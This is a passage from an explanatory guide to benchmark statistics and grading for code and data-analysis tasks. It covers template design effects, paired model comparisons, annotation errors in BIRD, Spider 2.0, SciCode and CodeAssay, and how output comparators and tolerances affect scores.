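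Gaps between models also look larger in small categories. In CodeAssay's testing and code quality category, the best and worst of seven models are 40 percentage points apart, a difference of six tasks out of 15. In algorithms and data structures, they are 10 points apart, or three tasks out of 30. Siddeeq and colleagues do not attribute the variation to subject, because the categories differ in size, complexity and number of tests.

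All of these intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work they represent, but most benchmark tasks are not. If the chosen tasks are unusually easy, the interval does not account for it.

### Tasks that share a template

The formulas also assume that tasks are independent. Two tasks from one template are not, because a model that misunderstands the template will probably fail both. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the *design effect*. If each template produces m tasks, then n tasks carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

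**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here ρ measures how similar results are within a template. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all tasks from a template pass or fail together.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions. ρ was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu drew such sets repeatedly, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates.

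The loss is much smaller when tasks share a source but involve different work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks from 12 projects, and ρ for a typical system was about 0.04. Forty tasks from only two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

Template effects can be large in code benchmarks too. On PowerCodeBench, resampling whole templates undid the finding that some models were equivalent. It also widened Wu and colleagues' 95% interval for the average first-attempt gain from documentation more than fivefold, from 29.8–32.1 points to 25.3–37.6 points, though the gain is still clear.

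*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to correct for this in language-model tests with *clustered standard errors*. The correction needs a reasonable number of templates, so writing more templates is safer than relying on it when there are few. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, 95% intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, as clusters, which changes the conclusions about some models that are adjacent in the ranking. Treating subjects as clusters makes sense if they represent a wider range of subjects that the test could have included. If the categories are fixed, however, differences between them add no sampling error. Qiu found that ordinary intervals were wide enough for a set of mathematics problems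 when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models usually attempt the same tasks, so comparing their separate intervals wastes information. A task that both pass or both fail doesn't show which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks that exactly one model passes. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

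Siddeeq and colleagues found 14 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, and none that Gemini solved and Claude missed. If each model were equally likely to win each of these tasks, the chance of a 14–0 split in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.0001. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol each solved two tasks that the other missed, which is no evidence of a difference between them.

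The paired test can detect a difference between two models even when their separate intervals overlap. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.3% (Wilson interval about 71–83%) and GPT-4o scored 87.0% (about 81–91%), and McNemar's test shows a clear difference between them.

Seven models make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about one pair would appear different by chance even if all seven models were equal. To account for this, *Holm's correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction, 12 of the 21 pairs in CodeAssay still differed significantly.

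Seefried and colleagues compared 15 models, or up to 105 pairs, on each of their five sets. On the harder version of Qiskit HumanEval, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.1%. The p-value for this gap was 0.016 before correcting for the number of comparisons and 0.23 after, and the top two models were not reliably different on any of the five sets. The correction would be too strict for someone who had planned to compare only those two models, but people generally pick the top two after seeing the results. The sets still separated strong models from weak ones well, with 340 of 471 comparisons significant.

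A benchmark is also less able to distinguish between models when its tasks are too easy. In CodeAssay, all seven models solved the same 120 of the 185 tasks under both of the prompts that Siddeeq and colleagues tried, so those tasks cannot help rank the models. Replacing them with harder tasks would help, but the score would then reflect a harder mix of work.

### Dividing 200 tasks among ten categories

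Suppose a team can build 200 data-analysis tasks, each from a different template, and knows roughly how often its users need each of ten categories. The team could divide the tasks equally or in proportion to use. The table also gives the smallest lead that could be significant within each category at the 5% level. This lead is 6 divided by the number of tasks in the category, because McNemar's test requires at least a 6–0 split among the tasks that only one of the two models passes. A 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06.

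| Category | Share of use | Tasks in proportion to use | Smallest significant lead | Tasks if divided equally | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and counting | 25% | 50 | 12 points | 20 | 30 points |
| Grouping and averages | 20% | 40 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Joining tables | 15% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Cleaning data | 10% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Dates and times | 8% | 16 | 38 | 20 | 30 |
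| Reshaping tables | 7% | 14 | 43 | 20 | 30 |
| Text fields | 5% | 10 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Statistical tests | 4% | 8 | 75 | 20 | 30 |
| Forecasting | 3% | 6 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Maps | 3% | 6 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

If the overall ranking of models should reflect users' work, the proportional division is better, because the plain average over tasks then has the right weights. For a model that passes 80% of tasks in every category, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. With 20 tasks per category, the team would have to weight the results by use, and the margin would grow to 6.8 points, the same as with about 131 proportionally divided tasks. If two models get different results on 40 of the 200 tasks, one must pass at least 27 of those 40 to be significantly better, which is a lead of 7 points overall. A team that considers all ten categories equally important should use 20 tasks in each for the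 overall ranking too.

The proportional division is nearly useless for comparing models on forecasting or maps. Each has only six tasks, so one model would have to pass all six and the other fail all six for the difference to be significant. Equal division helps, but it still requires a large lead of 30 points. If the team tests all ten categories and applies Holm's correction, the first significant result needs at least a 9–0 split, or a 45-point lead. Merging the categories into four groups of 50 tasks would be better, because a 6–0 split would then be a 12-point lead. If one category matters most, it could have 110 tasks and the other nine 10 each, which is enough to notice a complete failure in any of those nine.

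These are the smallest leads that could count as significant, and the benchmark would often miss a real difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between models that disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the team would need about 155 tasks in each category, or 1,550 across all ten. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, can do this kind of calculation before the team writes any tasks.

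## How are reference code and expected outputs produced, and how often are they wrong?

Benchmark authors usually write the reference code first and run it to get the expected output. This avoids arithmetic and copying mistakes, but if the code is faulty, the expected output is usually wrong too, and the benchmark then rejects correct programs. Such faults are common. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in more than half of the items examined from two widely used database benchmarks.

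### From a query to a stored output

For the orders query, an author writes the SQL, saves a fixed copy of the table and records the version of the database software, since a change to the data or the software can change the output. Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, is built on enterprise databases. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* reports that many of the benchmark's datasets keep changing, while the stored answers come from a snapshot of unknown date. A correct program run on current data can therefore fail.

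Software versions matter most for code that depends on large libraries. SciCode is a benchmark of research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran each model's programs under two fixed sets of versions of NumPy and SciPy, Python's main numerical libraries, and accepted a program if it passed under either. Of 287 subproblems, 7 to 9 per model had failed only because of incompatible versions and passed under this rule.

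If the reference code uses random numbers, the author also sets the *seed*, the starting value for the software's random sequence. The seed makes the reference code repeatable, but the output still isn't a fair target for other programs, because a correct program may draw its random numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result. One SciCode test, a simulation of a helium atom, depended on one particular sequence. Hu and colleagues replaced the test with a check that the average energy falls within a small margin of the known value.

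The author then runs the code, looks at the output and stores it. Some outputs are useless for grading even if they are right. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) is one of several projects that have corrected items from BIRD, a large database benchmark. It treats an empty expected output as an error, because a program that always returns nothing would match it. The project changed the conditions in such queries until they returned something. It dropped queries that the database could not answer, such as one about discontinued products when no column recorded whether a product was still on sale.

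Running the reference code again, preferably on a clean machine, reveals outputs that depend on the date, an unsaved file or an unspecified row order. It cannot reveal that the code answers the wrong question. Suppose the author of the orders tuple had written `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March'`, which counts orders instead of customers. It would return 2 on every run. In the notation of the first section, the second run only tests whether:

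**same(r(x), r(x)) = 1**

This holds for any program that gives the same output each time, right or wrong.

A better check is to have a second person write a separate program from the query, the data and the notes, without seeing the reference code or the expected output. If the two outputs differ, one of the programs is wrong or the query has two readings, and the authors can fix either problem before release. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because the reference code can still be wrong. On the four rows of the orders table, a colleague who correctly counted customers would also get 2, and the mistake would go unnoticed. The second table from the first section, with Ana's two March orders, would expose it. Two people can also make the same mistake, especially if they trained on the same guidelines.

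Few benchmark teams report checks of this kind. *How Should We Build A Benchmark?* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined the papers and released files of 274 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and found no quality checks on the data for about 70% of them. Teams had reviewed items by hand for 22.6% of the benchmarks, checked the data by running the code for only 2.2%, and checked it with a language model for 1.5%. Some teams may have done checks they did not report. More than 18% of the benchmarks served as sources for later ones, so an undetected error can spread. Cao and colleagues used their findings to write a checklist of 55 criteria, which includes running the reference code and manually reviewing at least some items.

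### PowerCodeBench: answers from a simulator

Wu and colleagues automated nearly the whole process for PowerCodeBench, their benchmark for the electricity-grid library pandapower. The generator selects from 39 grids, with 4 to 9,241 buses (connection points), and 15 families of task, such as power flow, short circuits or simulation over time. It produces the reference code along with each query. A fixed seed makes the selection repeatable.

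The 2,000 items have four levels of difficulty. They vary in the number of steps and in whether the query names the part of the grid to change or gives a rule for finding it:

| Level | Items | Example, shortened | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, part named | 600 | Run two units of transformer 51 in parallel, disconnect line 54 and report the lowest voltage. | 0.9861 of the nominal voltage |
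| Several steps, part named | 600 | Find the most loaded line when single components fail. Add a generator at bus 9, take that line out of service and report the highest line loading. | 137.875% |
| One step, part given by a rule | 400 | Add a parallel circuit to the most heavily loaded line and report the loading of transformer 5. | 68.062% |
| Several steps, part given by a rule | 400 | Switch off the generator with the highest output. If any line is loaded above 110.1%, disconnect line 1066. Report the lowest voltage. | 0.9820 of the nominal voltage |

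At the hardest level, the program must first work out which part to change, but the query specifies every later step. If the model could make its own decisions, later results would depend on them and there would be no single expected output. For the two levels that use rules, Wu and colleagues also searched the wording for numbers that would reveal which part to change.

The generator produces the expected output by running the reference code on a fixed copy of the grid and reading one number or true/false value from a specified table of results, so nobody enters answers by hand. An item enters the benchmark only if the code finishes, the simulation reaches a valid solution, the voltages and connections make physical sense, and the final value falls in a plausible range for that family of task. The simulation can fail to reach a solution because grid calculations often work by repeated approximation,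 which does not always *converge*, or settle on an answer. The generator replaces items that fail any of these checks. Wu and colleagues apply the checks only to the reference code, and grade models' programs only on whether they run and return the right value.

The filters remove broken simulations and absurd values. They are less useful for catching a reference program that runs properly but does the wrong analysis. For example, if the program reported the lowest voltage before disconnecting a line instead of after, the value would probably still look plausible.

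Because the items come from templates, a single mistake can affect many of them. An error in the reference code of the largest template could affect 171 items, or 8.6% of the benchmark. But the authors could correct all 171 by fixing that code, and they can regenerate the entire benchmark when a new version of pandapower changes the results. If the 2,000 programs had been written separately, the authors would have to look for each mistake individually.

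### Starting from a published answer

In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) started from published answers and then searched for code to support them. Their benchmark, ConDABench, draws on 338 data-analysis articles, notebooks and scientific papers with public data. A language model extracted 2,398 query-answer pairs, and a second model checked that the article supported each pair.

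An article might report that the ratings of low-budget horror films have almost no relation to their budgets, with a correlation of −0.1259. The query is to compute this correlation, but the article doesn't define "low-budget". A model that writes code is given the query and the data but not the answer, and has to find a definition that gives the published figure. A second model compares the result with the answer and returns hints, such as trying other budget limits. In this example, the limit that gives the published figure is one million dollars.

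The hints must not give the answer away. Suppose a query asks for the average age in the largest university department, and the code wrongly picks psychology. If the reviewing model replies that the largest department is history, the code-writing model can insert that name instead of writing code to find it. Dutta and colleagues therefore had the reviewing model check each hint for leaks before sending it.

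The search succeeded for 1,420 of the 2,398 pairs, or 59.2%. In most of the failures, either the article's statement did not follow from the data alone, or someone had updated the data after the article appeared. Experts then examined 275 of the successful items and found that 92.7% needed no correction.

Unlike a rerun, this method checks the code against an answer from someone else's analysis. If independent code reproduces a published figure to four decimal places, both are probably right. The evidence weakens as the model tries more options, because it may eventually find a budget limit that gives the right number for the wrong reason. However, 1,317 of the 1,420 items took fewer than three rounds of search. The method also discards sound analyses that the model fails to reconstruct, so the remaining items may be easier than the original work.

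### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD has more than 12,000 queries over 95 databases. Many items come with a note, called evidence, that explains a term or formula. Researchers usually work with its development set of 1,534 public items, or with Mini-Dev, a selection of 500. Two annotators worked independently on the original items and experts then reviewed them, which is close to the blind check described above. Spider 2.0 also checked its items, correcting 45% in one round of validation and 5% in the next.

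Jin and Zhu still found errors in 263 of the 498 different items in Mini-Dev (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake database service, they found errors in 76 of the 121 items with public reference code (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four types, and some items had more than one:

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
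| The SQL does not do what the query asks | A query asks for the weather near a given latitude and longitude, and the SQL enters the two numbers in the wrong order. | 77 | 37 |
| The SQL misinterprets the data or the structure of the database | A student club's database spreads an event's budget over several rows, and the SQL does not add them up. | 152 | 44 |
| The item relies on wrong knowledge of the field | A note says that grades 1 to 12 are the same as "K-12", which includes kindergarten. | 28 | 9 |
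| The query is ambiguous | A query asks for the doctor's diagnosis, but two tables have a column for diagnoses. | 78 | 18 |

More than half of the faulty items in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data. In BIRD's database of California schools, one column separates schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled this column "unuseful", and five reference programs that should have selected only schools leave it out. Someone who checked the query and the SQL without looking at the data would not notice the mistake.

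The share of expected outputs that are wrong may be lower than the 52.8% error rate. Jin and Zhu count an ambiguous query as an error even if the SQL follows a reasonable reading of it, and a faulty program can return the right result on the stored data. BIRD's leaderboard lists a score of 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. They could hardly have scored that high if half the expected outputs were wrong, unless they tended to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

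Other audits of BIRD disagree about how many items are faulty. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random items by hand and summarised earlier counts by the developers of two error-finding tools, NL2SQL-BUGs and SQLDriller. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 items, and the company Arcwise had its own experts examine Mini-Dev.

| Audit | BIRD items | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
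| NL2SQL-BUGs | Development set | 6.9% |
| *MCI-SQL* | Development set | 26.9% |
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random development items | 34% |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 random development items | 48% |
| SQLDriller | Development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and Zhu | Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

Chance could explain some of the differences between the small samples, but not a range from 7% to 53%. The auditors defined errors differently and put different amounts of effort into finding them. Still, all but one of the audits found errors in at least a quarter of the items, which is a serious problem for a benchmark. Most of MCI-SQL's corrections changed only the SQL. SpotIt, which searches for data on which two SQL programs disagree, likewise found that the reference code was often the faulty one.

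### What the errors do to rankings

If errors lowered every system's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. To test whether it does, Jin and Zhu took 100 random items from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed the SQL in 41 items, the question in 19, the note in 17, the data in six and the database description in one.

The task in one of these items is to find the driver with the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference code sorted the lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes because the character 1 comes before 2. The query also didn't specify the year of the race or whether to return the driver's name or number. Jin and Zhu rewrote the query and the SQL. They also added a lap of just over 11 minutes to the data, so that a program that sorts times as text would now return the wrong driver.

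They then ran all 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce on both the original and the corrected items. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR fell nine places even though its score improved slightly, because other systems improved more. Systems moved five places on average.

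CHESS had been losing points for correct SQL. In 12 of the items it gained, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference SQL, and in 11 of those, CHESS's original program already matched the corrected reference. Five of the 12 original references had omitted DISTINCT from a count, the same mistake as counting orders instead of customers. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake as the annotators in two items and lost credit for them after the correction. Its score fell from 56% to 52%.

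Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.85 between the rankings on the 100 original items and on the full development set, so the sample represented the benchmark reasonably well. It was only 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected items.

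The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Many of the systems had similar scores, so a few items could move a system several places, and the corrected ranking may not be exact. But the result is still strong evidence against relying on the original order. Correcting only the SQL would not have been enough, because the ranking produced that way, with faulty questions and notes left alone, had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

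Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They estimated that 37% of the development set has errors and calculated how much this could distort scores. They found that differences of up to about 5 points between two systems were not reliable, and they could not distinguish the top system from the next 20.

### Corrected releases

The BIRD team has corrected its data more than once. On its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, it asked users in June 2023 to report errors and released a cleaner development set that September. The same models scored higher on the cleaner set, with GPT-4 rising from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT from 37.22% to 42.24%.

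A larger revision followed on 6 November 2025. According to BIRD (2025), five doctoral researchers led a review of every development item, with help from experienced engineers and master's students. They clarified queries, shortened notes and corrected SQL. The team thanked Arcwise and other users for reporting problems. It also argued that some ambiguity is inherent in natural language, and it plans to add a test in which models can ask for clarification.

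The revision left unchanged 47 of the 68 faulty items that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample. The BIRD team may regard some of these as acceptably ambiguous, but probably not those with plainly incorrect SQL. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to fatigue and unfamiliar subject matter, which also caused the original mistakes.

XLANG Lab announced a major update to *Spider 2.0* on 29 October 2025, which fixed a fault in the grading software and refreshed the affected scores. The lab also updated its reference SQL that day. Jin and Zhu had used the version from 20 August, so their 62.8% figure describes the older release. Neither update was a reply to their paper, which appeared in January 2026. XLANG Lab now warns that scores may shift slightly as it continues to check the grading, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version.

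### Errors in Python and scientific benchmarks

Database benchmarks are not the only ones with these problems. For CodeAssay, the set of 185 Python tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues had a second author attack each task before release. This author looked for mistakes in the reference code, behaviour that the tests required but the description never mentioned, and wrong programs that could pass. The team kept full records for the first 138 tasks, of which 87 had at least one defect:

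| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests that a wrong program can pass | 59 |
| Tests that require behaviour missing from the description | 28 |
| Reference code that fails or contradicts its own tests | 7 |
| Too similar to another task | 6 |
| Security flaw in the reference code | 5 |
| Badly posed task, or a fault in how it handles simultaneous operations | 3 |

The seven contradictory references show one advantage of writing tests separately from the code. When a benchmark gets its expected output by running the reference code, the two always match, even if the code is wrong. Someone writing a separate test has to state the right answer independently, so a mismatch reveals an error in either the test or the code.

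Siddeeq and colleagues dropped three tasks and repaired the rest. They then used both the old and the new tests to grade programs that models had already written for 135 tasks. Of 1,890 grades, 170 changed, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score moved only from 91.0% to 91.2% because these changes almost cancelled out, so a stable average is poor evidence that a benchmark's grades are right. The gap between the best and worst models under the standard prompt still doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

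Most of the defects found in SciCode pushed scores down. Each main problem consists of several subproblems that build on one another, and a model gets credit for a main problem only if it solves all of them. Hu and colleagues, who include physics specialists, examined the 65 problems in the test set, worked out the answers again, and had a second expert recheck each suspected defect. They confirmed 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct solution to fail.

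The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was an expected output that depended on a convention the prompt never stated. One problem was to split a matrix into two factors in a standard way. Two answers that differed only in the sign of some entries were equally valid, but the test accepted only one. In another 33 cases, the expected output was wrong. In one of these, the reference formula had a minus sign instead of a plus, so it produced a matrix without the properties that the physics requires. Nine more outputs were invalid or impossible to reproduce.

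Of the 192 defects that could cause correct work to be rejected, 150 were recognisable only to someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. Hu and colleagues removed one problem, about focusing a laser beam, because it did not determine a unique answer.

They tested 12 recent models on the original and corrected versions of the remaining 64 problems. Scores on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and on main problems from 9–27% to 69–92%. Main problems gained more because one faulty test could fail an entire problem, and 58 of the 64 had at least one such defect. The ranking of the models also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first on the original main problems to sixth on the corrected ones.

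Better grading accounts for only part of the improvement, because Hu and colleagues also added missing information to the prompts. A model that had guessed the wrong convention was now told which one to use. They argue that this left the science just as hard. For the four models they examined closely, they traced every newly passed subproblem to a documented correction. But Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, and a separate group of experts might question some of the changes. Even so, the original scores badly understated what these models could do. Audits of SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, have also found tests that reject correct work.

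### Review by AI agents

An expert may need an hour or more to check one difficult item, so researchers increasingly use AI systems to decide where to look. Jin and Zhu built an agent on OpenAI's o3 model that reads an item, writes a small database query to test one part of the reference SQL, runs it and uses the result to choose the next check. It can repeat this up to 30 times before reporting any problems. On Mini-Dev, it took about five steps and cost $0.44 per item.

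Two people then independently examined each item the agent had flagged. They ran database queries and consulted reference works, for example to confirm that K-12 includes kindergarten. If they disagreed, the whole team discussed the item. The team upheld 228 of the agent's 274 flags in Mini-Dev, a *precision* of 83%, and 70 of 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow, or 89%. However, the reviewers read the agent's explanation before deciding, so they may have accepted some arguments that they would not have made themselves.

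Precision doesn't measure how many errors the agent missed. Arcwise's experts had already found 161 faulty items in Mini-Dev, and the agent detected 138 of them, or 85.7%. If it found the same share of all errors, its 228 confirmed finds would imply a total of about 266, close to the 263 that Jin and Zhu reported. The real total may be higher, because errors that are hard for people to spot may also be hard for the agent to detect. Jin and Zhu checked other items from the same databases for similar mistakes, but they did not examine every unflagged item as closely as the flagged ones.

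Several models can also solve each query independently, as human blind solvers would. If four models agree but the reference code differs, the reference code is suspect. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if each model is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. But models often share training data and tendencies, so their mistakes are not fully independent. Zhou and colleagues use models from different companies to reduce this problem, and their system learns which model to trust for each kind of SQL.

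They tested the system on 298 BIRD items that people had checked. The *F1 score* combines precision with the share of errors found and is 1 for a perfect detector. It was 0.92 for their system, 0.89 for a simple majority vote of the same models, and 0.84 for Jin and Zhu's agent without human review.

It is riskier to approve an item because the models agree with its reference code. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a review that cleared 1,193 of BIRD's 1,534 development items because three models agreed. At most 22% of the items could then be faulty, but Zhou and colleagues found errors in 34% of their random sample. If their estimate is about right, the models approved many faulty items. The models may have misread the query in the same way as whoever wrote the reference code, or a wrong program may have returned the right output on the stored data.

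Agents that read code without running checks appear to miss much more. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave an AI auditor short Python programs that had all passed a few visible tests, though some failed a larger hidden set. After eight readings of each program, the auditor had flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. The programs were written by a model, not reference code, and were hard cases because they had already passed some tests. In one group of 56 faulty programs, the auditor flagged 10 on a single reading, and 25 when it was also told to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The added instruction may also have increased false alarms.

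Many of the faults that the auditor missed may have been faults in the benchmark. In the first three groups of models that Dong tried, every auditor missed the same 57 programs. For 44 of them, two AI raters judged that the description did not settle what the hidden tests expected. An auditor cannot find a conflict with a requirement that the description leaves out. To estimate how many errors an AI review has missed, people need to solve a random sample of the unflagged queries themselves, without seeing the reference code.

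## How does the grader decide that two outputs are the same?

The comparator has to ignore harmless differences, such as 66.67 where the benchmark stores 66.7, to avoid false rejections. But if it is too loose, it misses real mistakes and causes false acceptances. The best rule depends on the type of output.

### Single values

Whole numbers and true/false values are the simplest to compare because they need no rounding, so the comparator can require an exact match. PowerCodeBench, the electricity-grid benchmark of Wu and colleagues, does this for its 108 whole-number and 44 true/false outputs. A tolerance could accept wrong answers here. If a query asks which line carries the heaviest load and the answer is line 54, then line 55 is wrong, even though the numbers are close. True/false outputs are easy to guess, since a program that always prints True passes every item whose answer is True.

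The other 1,848 outputs are decimal numbers. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits. Comparators therefore usually allow a small difference. A common rule, which Python's NumPy library follows, accepts output a for expected output b if:

**|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|**

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a share of the expected value, so it allows larger differences for larger numbers. The absolute tolerance matters mainly when the expected value is near zero, because the relative tolerance then allows almost no difference.

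PowerCodeBench sets the absolute tolerance (atol) to 0.001 and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 1%. Wu and colleagues call this a mixed tolerance but do not specify whether to add the two parts or take the larger one. The choice hardly matters for one item, which asks for the highest line loading in a grid and has an expected output of 137.875%. The allowed difference is 1.380 if the parts are added and 1.379 if only the larger one is used, so the comparator accepts anything from about 136.5% to 139.3% either way.

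The same 1% is less suitable for voltages, which pandapower gives as a fraction of the nominal value. In a working grid, they usually stay within several percent of 1. If the expected output is 0.9861, the grader accepts at least anything from 0.976 to 0.996. That includes 0.9820, the expected output of another item about a different grid. The tolerance should be small compared with the errors that likely mistakes would cause, and a tighter one does reduce false acceptances on this benchmark. The absolute tolerance can also be too large. For example, if it is 0.001 and the expected output is 0.0004, the grader accepts zero.

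For text, a comparator can require identical characters or first *normalise* both outputs, for example by removing extra spaces and converting capitals to lower case. Ignoring case lets "ana" match a stored answer of "Ana", which an exact comparison would reject, but it also makes the product codes b7 and B7 match, even if they belong to different products. Comparing numbers as text is especially awkward because 0.5, 0.50 and 1/2 are equal but written differently.

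Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, tested how much the choice of comparator matters by grading the same saved answers to 1,819 mathematics problems with several of them. One required identical text after normalisation, another accepted numbers within 0.0001, and a third used the algebra library SymPy to check whether two expressions were equal. A Qwen model scored 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.6% respectively. The choice barely mattered, but a problem counted as solved if any of 32 answers passed, so a model that wrote one correct answer in a form the comparator rejected had 31 other chances.

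### Tables and sets

With tables, the comparator also has to deal with row order, duplicate rows, column order, column names and extra columns. BIRD, the database benchmark, uses a rule called *execution accuracy*, which Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, give as a formula. In the notation of the first section, with x for the data, p for the model's program and y for the expected output, it is:

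**p passes if, for every possible row t, t is in p(x) exactly when t is in y.**

Two tables match if they contain the same distinct rows, regardless of order or duplicates. Suppose the query on the shop's orders must return the customer's name for every order, in alphabetical order. Ana ordered twice, so the expected output is Ana, Ana, Ben, Cho. The table below shows how three comparators would grade five outputs. The middle comparator ignores order but counts duplicates.

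| Rows returned | Does it do what the query asks? | Same rows, same order | Same rows, any order | BIRD's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana, Ben, Cho | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cho, Ben, Ana, Ana | No, the order is reversed | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ana, Ben, Cho | No, an order is missing | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ana, Ben, Ben, Ben, Cho | No, the counts are wrong | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ana March, Ana April, Ben March, Cho April | Yes, with an extra column | Fail | Fail | Fail |

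Comparing row order is fair only if the query specifies that order, including how to break ties. Otherwise the database may return the rows in any order, so a better default is to ignore order but still count duplicates. Ignoring duplicates too makes sense when the answer is a set, as in "Which customers ordered in March?", but not when repeated rows carry information.

BIRD's rule ignores column names but not column order, so the row (Ana, 2) does not match (2, Ana). In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) list column order, column names and row order among the differences that can cause a comparator to reject a correct result. They argue that how strict the comparison should be depends on its purpose. In a business tool, rejecting a useful answer may be worse than accepting one with a minor flaw, while benchmark designers often prefer a rule that is objective and easy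 to reproduce.

Tables with decimals are harder to compare, because checking for identical rows doesn't allow for small differences. Rounding first helps, but close values can still round differently, as 2.499 and 2.501 do when rounded to whole numbers. It is safer to pair up the rows, for instance by customer name, and then apply a tolerance to each number.

Spider 2.0 allows extra columns and accepts several stored answers for some items. Allowing extra columns would let the last output in the table above pass. This is reasonable when a query doesn't specify which columns to return, but it also lets a program submit more than one guess. Asked how many customers the shop has, a program could return 3, the number of customers, in one column and 4, the number of orders, in another, and it would pass. If the comparator also looks for each expected column separately and ignores row order, it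 can accept a table that pairs values with the wrong names. A table that gives Ana one order, Ben two and Cho one would match the correct table, which gives Ana two and the others one each, because each column contains the right values.

Storing several answers helps when a query has more than one reasonable interpretation. If the question is "Which month had the most orders?" and March and April tie, the grader can accept March, April or both. But the benchmark's designers have to anticipate every acceptable answer, and each one they add makes it easier to pass by luck.

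### Plots and several values at once

Two correct plots of the same data can differ in colour, font and size, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would reject many correct plots. A comparator can instead read the chart type, the plotted values and any required labels from the plotting software. This method ignores most of the plot's appearance, so a chart with unreadable, overlapping labels could pass. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for a single value in every item, and leave plots and multiple tables to future work. Their harness substitutes dummy versions for the commands that would display a figure.

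When a query asks for several values, the output must show which is which. If the query asks for the number of customers and orders in the shop, an answer of "3, 4" is ambiguous unless the query specifies which number comes first. A *closed answer format* solves this by prescribing the labels and the form of each value, such as `customers=3; orders=4`. *InfiAgent-DABench* (2024), a benchmark of data-analysis questions, uses closed formats. They make comparison simple, but a correct answer can fail because of its punctuation.

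An output usually passes only if every value in it matches, so each extra value adds another chance of a false rejection. If a comparator wrongly rejected each correct value 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject a correct output with ten values 18% of the time.

The danger is much greater if the harness checks values that the query never requested. Seefried and colleagues found this in QuantumBenchEval, their own benchmark of 96 quantum-computing tasks. For one topic, the grading software checked exact resource figures that the prompts did not specify. For another, it required a number for reproducibility without telling the model what form the number should take. The team removed only these checks, kept all the tests of correctness and graded the same saved programs again:

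| Topic | GPT-6 Astra, original grading | GPT-6 Astra, corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
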